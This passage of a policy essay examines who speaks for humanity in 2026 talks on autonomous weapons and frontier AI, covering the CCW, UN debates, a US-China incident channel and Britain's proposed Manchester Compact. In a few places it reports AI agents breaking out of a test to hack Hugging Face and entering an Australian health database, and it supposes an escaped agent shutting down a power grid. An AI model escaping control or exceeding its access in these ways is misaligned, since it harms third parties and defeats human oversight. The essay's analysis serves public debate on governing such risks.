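Delegates who wanted a treaty had more freedom than they used, because any of them could have refused the final text. States had done this in 2011, when the United States proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. About 50 states rejected it because most of them had already joined a stricter treaty elsewhere.

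In 2026 there was no stricter treaty to fall back on. The expert group's mandate had run out, so a refusal would have ended the talks. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Meyer said on Friday, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). He added that having no deal would be "terrible for human beings". He was appealing to humanity to argue for accepting less. He may have been right, but the same argument can be made in 2028, and Russia and the United States now know that it works.

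### Treaties without the major powers

The CCW has passed no new law regulating a weapon in 30 years, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Its newest protocol, from 2003, is about clearing explosives after a war. States that gave up on the CCW, or on other forums that need consensus, have taken two main routes.

One possible forum for a treaty is the UN General Assembly, which can open negotiations and adopt a text by vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. In December 2024, the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that set up consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, though agreeing to hold a meeting is much easier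 than accepting a ban.

A treaty adopted by vote doesn't bind states that don't join it. The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it. The same could easily happen with an Assembly treaty on autonomous weapons, because its main opponents are military powers, whereas the Arms Trade Treaty's were three isolated governments.

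The other route is for willing states to meet on their own. In 1996 a CCW conference agreed to only weak limits on landmines. That October Canada invited governments to come back within about a year and sign a complete ban, and 122 of them did so in December 1997. Norway led a similar process that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, wants a similar "parallel process" for AI weapons.

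The landmine treaty achieved a lot even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and the legal trade nearly stopped. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, although the end of several wars also helped. Even the United States hardly used landmines for decades.

Then Russia, which had never joined the treaty, laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale. The United States sent Ukraine mines in 2024. By early 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had left the treaty. Members had followed the ban while they felt safe, but these five were unwilling to keep following it next to a hostile army that was not bound by it.

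A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers would face that problem from the start. It would also be harder to enforce through shame than a ban on landmines. Armies could give up landmines without losing many battles, whereas American and Russian planners seem to think autonomy may decide the next war. Anyone who finds a mine knows what it is, but the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person approved its last attack, since the difference could be a software setting.

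Even so, a treaty of this kind could keep the weapons out of most of the world's armies and discourage companies in member countries from making them. It could also change what the major powers will accept. The United States resisted negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW until 2007, when it agreed to do so a few months after Norway started its own process. Presumably Washington preferred a mild treaty it could help write to a strict one written without it. States that want binding rules have until 2028 to prepare their own alternative, which Russia can't veto.

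## Whom have states spoken for in talks on frontier AI?

Talks on frontier AI have produced much less text than the talks on autonomous weapons. Delegates have no draft treaty to negotiate, so the evidence of whom they speak for comes mostly from speeches, group statements and one short agreement between the United States and China.

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

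### Five governments at the Security Council

France held the Council's rotating presidency that month and convened the Council on 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people could lose control of it. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of a test and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

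The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. It argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry. According to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, said that AI should not advance faster than people's ability to understand and control its risks, and urged states to write common rules at the UN. Everyone could benefit from that, but France would also gain influence if decisions moved to New York, because it has a veto in the Council and only a small share of the frontier AI industry.

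The American speaker was Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. In 2025 he had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In 2026 he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The substance had hardly changed, but the new wording was milder because a warning about where dialogue might lead implies that the dialogue will continue.

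This position is defensible, because Kratsios answers, through the president, to American voters, while an international body might answer to nobody in particular, or to a majority of governments that nobody elected. He also didn't pretend to speak for the world, which Morgenthau would have approved of. But the US government is the only one with direct authority over most of the leading AI companies, and Americans are about 4 percent of the world's people. If no international body may limit those companies and the US government chooses not to, the other 96 percent have to rely on the companies' own restraint. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a commentary on the 2025 speech, takes its message to be that the United States will lead the world in AI "in perpetuity", which would make that dependence permanent.

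China made the most direct appeal to humanity. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI the common wealth of all humanity and said it must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also made requests that would help China. He said that every state should be free to choose its own AI suppliers and that nobody should form exclusive "small circles" or force others to take sides. He invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China proposed. At another Council debate two months later, he urged governments to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers" (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). Delegates would have known he meant the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced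 chips to China since 2022.

Fu could be right even though his position overlaps with Chinese interests. A poor country gains from being able to buy the cheapest model, or to download one and adapt it. A criminal who wants to break into a bank gains from this too. Fu called for tougher action against terrorists and gangs who misuse AI and also asked states to encourage open-source AI, but he didn't reconcile the two requests. A delegate for humanity would have to weigh them against each other.

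Russia's representative said that the way to reduce the risks is to keep AI under human control, but that each state should choose its own controls and any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Those terms would give Russia a veto and exclude companies and campaigners. Russia insisted on roughly the same terms in the weapons talks two months later.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for safe systems and more openness from AI companies, and said people would get AI's full benefits only with safeguards. Of the five positions, this sounds the least self-serving, although Britain had its own plans for leading the talks.

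Human control of AI was a popular demand. Russia asked for it, China wants people to keep the final decision over military AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same meeting that companies should not build systems they can't show are controllable. But the phrase "human control" doesn't specify which humans, so it would cover even a dictator who uses an obedient AI system to watch the whole population. Russia means each government on its own territory, and Barrot presumably meant governments acting together.

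### What the outsiders asked for

France had also invited four people who represented no government: Altman, the scientist Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Some of them spoke for humanity more freely than the delegates did. Amodei said that AI, if managed badly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman appealed to "the collective good" and said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". (The word "alone" keeps a place for the labs.)

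Nobody elected these men, and three of them run companies with a great deal at stake. Delangue, for instance, recommended wider use of open-source tools, which are his company's business. Still, all four asked for better reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, along with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

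Incident reporting is a good candidate for a first universal rule because governments would have to admit what has gone wrong without having to stop anything, though companies and ministries may find even that painful.

### Why delegates in Geneva talked about access

Nearly 170 states took part in the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! analysis by three legal scholars. If humanity can authorise delegates through their governments, this meeting came closer to having that authorisation than any other on AI.

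It was less suited to argument. Even at three minutes each, 170 national statements would take eight and a half hours, and there were more than 4,200 participants, including companies and campaigners.

The statements show that governments differ over whose interests count. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its joint statement with China. Nor did Japan, Turkey or a group of states that promotes help with AI skills and equipment mention them in their statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay said that AI should be grounded in international human rights law.

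These omissions are weak evidence of what the governments think about human rights. At least one member of the Group of 77, Uruguay, wanted to mention rights even though the joint text did not, and a bloc that large can usually say only what none of its members objects to. Japan is a democracy, and leaving rights out of one short speech doesn't mean that its government is against them.

Omitting human rights matters for people whose governments serve them badly, because these rights are largely claims that people can make against their own state. If a delegate asks only for the rights of states, a citizen under surveillance gains nothing from having a national delegation at the talks. The Group of 77 and China left these claims out of their statement, which came nearest to representing a majority of humanity because their countries hold most of the world's people.

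Nearly everyone wanted access to AI. EJIL: Talk! finds that access is the only recurring theme that both fits the UN's role in development and could lead to real commitments. It describes this as access to the technology together with the ability to govern it.

Delegates have good reasons to prefer the subject of access. If a fund paid for a computing centre in each of ten countries, each country's delegate could point to a visible gain. A safety rule protects countries whether or not they helped to get it, and the accidents it prevents are hard for a delegate to show to a minister. Expanding access also requires little of the United States and China, whose companies want customers anyway, and a democracy and a dictatorship can sign the same agreement without settling what either may do with the computers.

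Access to AI would do much good, particularly if it went beyond a subscription to somebody else's model. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) reports that Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Security Council in 2025 that the leading models work less well in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions. She argued that patching gaps afterwards can't fix this. Her remedies included models that need less data and computing power, and public infrastructure that poorer countries could share. A delegate who took that seriously would ask for money to train local researchers as well as cheaper models.

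Safety got less attention. Participants often called for some coordination of rules, but an EJIL: Talk! post finds very little in the statements about where states would make sure that AI doesn't threaten peace or security. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

### A channel between two rivals

Three days after Kratsios warned the Council against global governance, his government announced an agreement on AI with China. The agreement resulted from President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and both governments published statements on 26 September.

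China and the United States both said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the channel separately from the two countries' AI dialogue, whose next round was due in November. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), does not distinguish between the two and calls China's one-page statement "light on details". Much of what it reports from the White House statement concerns a new trade board, ten million tonnes a year of American coal, supplies of rare earths, and controls on chemicals used to make fentanyl. As reported, neither statement contains a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one or a promise to tell third countries.

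It isn't clear whether the November round took place. Xi and Trump had also planned to meet that month at a summit in Shenzhen, and again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

Even a vague agreement like this could help people outside both countries. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company and shuts down part of China's power grid. Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Washington ordered the attack, and will retaliate if it still puts the chance above 50 percent after hearing Washington's explanation. Washington calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would say the same after a deliberate attack, Beijing learns nothing from the call, still puts the chance at 60 percent, and retaliates.

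Suppose Washington also hands over the agent's records, and that after a deliberate attack it could fake them convincingly only one time in four. The chance that the attack was deliberate falls to (0.6 × 0.25)/(0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4), or about 27 percent, and Beijing holds back. A war between the two would be a disaster for everybody, so the call would also make people in Lagos or Lima safer without their knowing about it.

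The example also shows that the channel needs a way to make denials believable. Delangue had suggested to the Council that companies should have to share full traces of what their agents do. Such records could make a denial believable, but they would also reveal a good deal about how the agent works, which neither government will want to show the other. The channel also requires both governments to take calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

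The agreement does little for other countries in smaller incidents. A line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia learn that an American agent was in its health database. The two governments have no duty to report to anyone else, and other countries may never learn what the two tell each other.

Governments did better after the Chernobyl accident. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the accident for more than two days, and admitted it only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, states including the Soviet Union signed a convention that requires a country to notify any other country that a nuclear accident may affect. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary, and armed forces would probably want the same exemption for AI. An AI version of the convention would still cover cases like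 Australia's.

The bilateral deal was easier to reach partly because only two governments had to agree. They could also bargain across subjects, since the same summit dealt with tariffs on about $30 billion of goods and extended a trade truce by two months. The deal doesn't slow either country's AI work, so neither has to worry about falling behind. Neither can free-ride, because a phone line is useful to each side only if both answer it. The deal also creates no authority above the two states, so Kratsios could accept it without contradicting what he had told the Council.

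A universal rule on testing or pausing frontier models has none of these advantages. It would require inspections and some sacrifice from the leading countries, and it would give other states a say over American and Chinese companies. The September agreement is evidence that rivals can cooperate where their interests already overlap, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept limits.

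Beijing-based analyst Wang Zichen told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular contact between officials suggests an effort to make relations more durable. If he is right, the two governments might later use the channel for something more ambitious, but each would still be responsible for the safety of its own people.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants to turn this into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

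- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and announced that Britain's AI Security Institute would share its expertise with other countries and publish draft international standards.

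In Saward's terms, this is a claim to represent everyone. Only British voters can remove Burnham's government, and nobody abroad asked him to speak for them. He does much better at representing their interests. If a model escapes its developer's control, it won't stay within one country, and each of the guardrails would protect a Kenyan about as well as a Briton. The second guardrail is the one all four outside speakers at the Council had asked for.

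The plan serves Britain too. If other countries adopt standards written in London and ask a British institute to test their models, Britain will have more influence over frontier AI than its industry alone would give it. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker". An honest broker can have interests, but it helps not to be allied with one of the parties. In the same week in September, Burnham announced a military partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) combines his hopes of "harnessing AI for good" with news that a British undersea drone had fired an American torpedo and a promise to use AI "to our advantage". Chinese officials can read this press release too, and it may lead them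 to doubt Britain's neutrality.

Burnham has also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". The principle is attractive, and it addresses the worry about dictators who keep AI under their own control. Taken literally, though, it excludes China, whose agreement he needs more than almost any other country's.

Other governments had shown little public support by early December. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, had reported in September that Trump rejects the kind of global rules Burnham wants. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies, and disagreements inside the British government. It describes the aim as uniting the rich countries around common standards, and its headline calls the project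 a "coalition of the willing". A coalition of rich countries could do a lot of good, since they have most of the money and many of the experts. But it would have a weaker claim to speak for humanity than the Dialogue in Geneva, where poor countries could at least speak.

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together in London in 2009 after the financial crisis. Agreement was somewhat easier then, because every country at the summit was already losing money and jobs and wanted the others to spend and lend. Washington and Beijing don't yet see AI as a common emergency, and the G20, like most such groups, works by consensus. Its leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, which is a long wait if the tipping point is as close as Burnham says.

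The British government is putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain could act sooner at home, but there is a case for this order because a company could respond to strict British rules by releasing its model everywhere else. Still, a government asking the world for independent checks on developers would be more persuasive if it already required them.

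### Can other people use these promises?

The historian E. H. Carr gave a sceptical reading of such claims in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), where he argued that powerful states tend to mistake their own interests for those of the whole world and to present them that way. His argument fits the record of 2026 rather well. France argued that humanity needs the UN, where France has a veto, and China argued that it needs free trade in AI. In an earlier speech, summarised in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), China called for AI "for good and for all" and credited Xi with charting the course.

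As in the weapons talks, whether a government asks for anything that would require a major sacrifice from it is a better test than its motives. The speeches do poorly by that standard. France perhaps comes closest to meeting it, since common rules would also bind Mistral, its leading AI company. The British government has promised £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, but most of this money protects people in Britain.

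A good reply to Carr is that others can use a government's words in ways it did not intend. The political theorist Jon Elster calls this the civilising force of hypocrisy. A speaker who wants to look impartial has to put a selfish demand in general terms, and those terms help other people too. When Fu says that every state may choose its own AI suppliers, he gives China's neighbours an argument for choosing American ones. Any country that suspects Chinese hackers can also quote his condemnation of using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty.

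The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Soviet Union signed it mainly to get Western acceptance of Europe's post-war borders, and agreed to passages on human rights in return. Those passages gave people with no delegate of their own commitments they could cite. Within a year, a group of dissidents in Moscow had begun to collect evidence that their government was breaking its word, and Western delegates raised such cases at the follow-up conferences the Act had provided for. The authorities imprisoned or exiled most of the Moscow group, and historians disagree about how much the Act contributed to the end of communist rule in 1989.

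Promises on AI would need some of the same features to be as useful. They have to be specific enough for others to tell when a government has broken them. A promise to use AI "for good" is too vague for that, but "quick to report incidents" is nearly precise enough. Britain is already passing a bill that requires operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and the Compact could set a similar limit for AI developers. States would also need a regular meeting where others could ask them awkward questions. The Global Dialogue could provide one each year, if delegates used some of their three minutes to ask about last year's promises.

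This works least well on the United States, which has promised the rest of the world very little. Its clearest commitment is the incident channel, and only the Chinese government can complain if the US doesn't answer.
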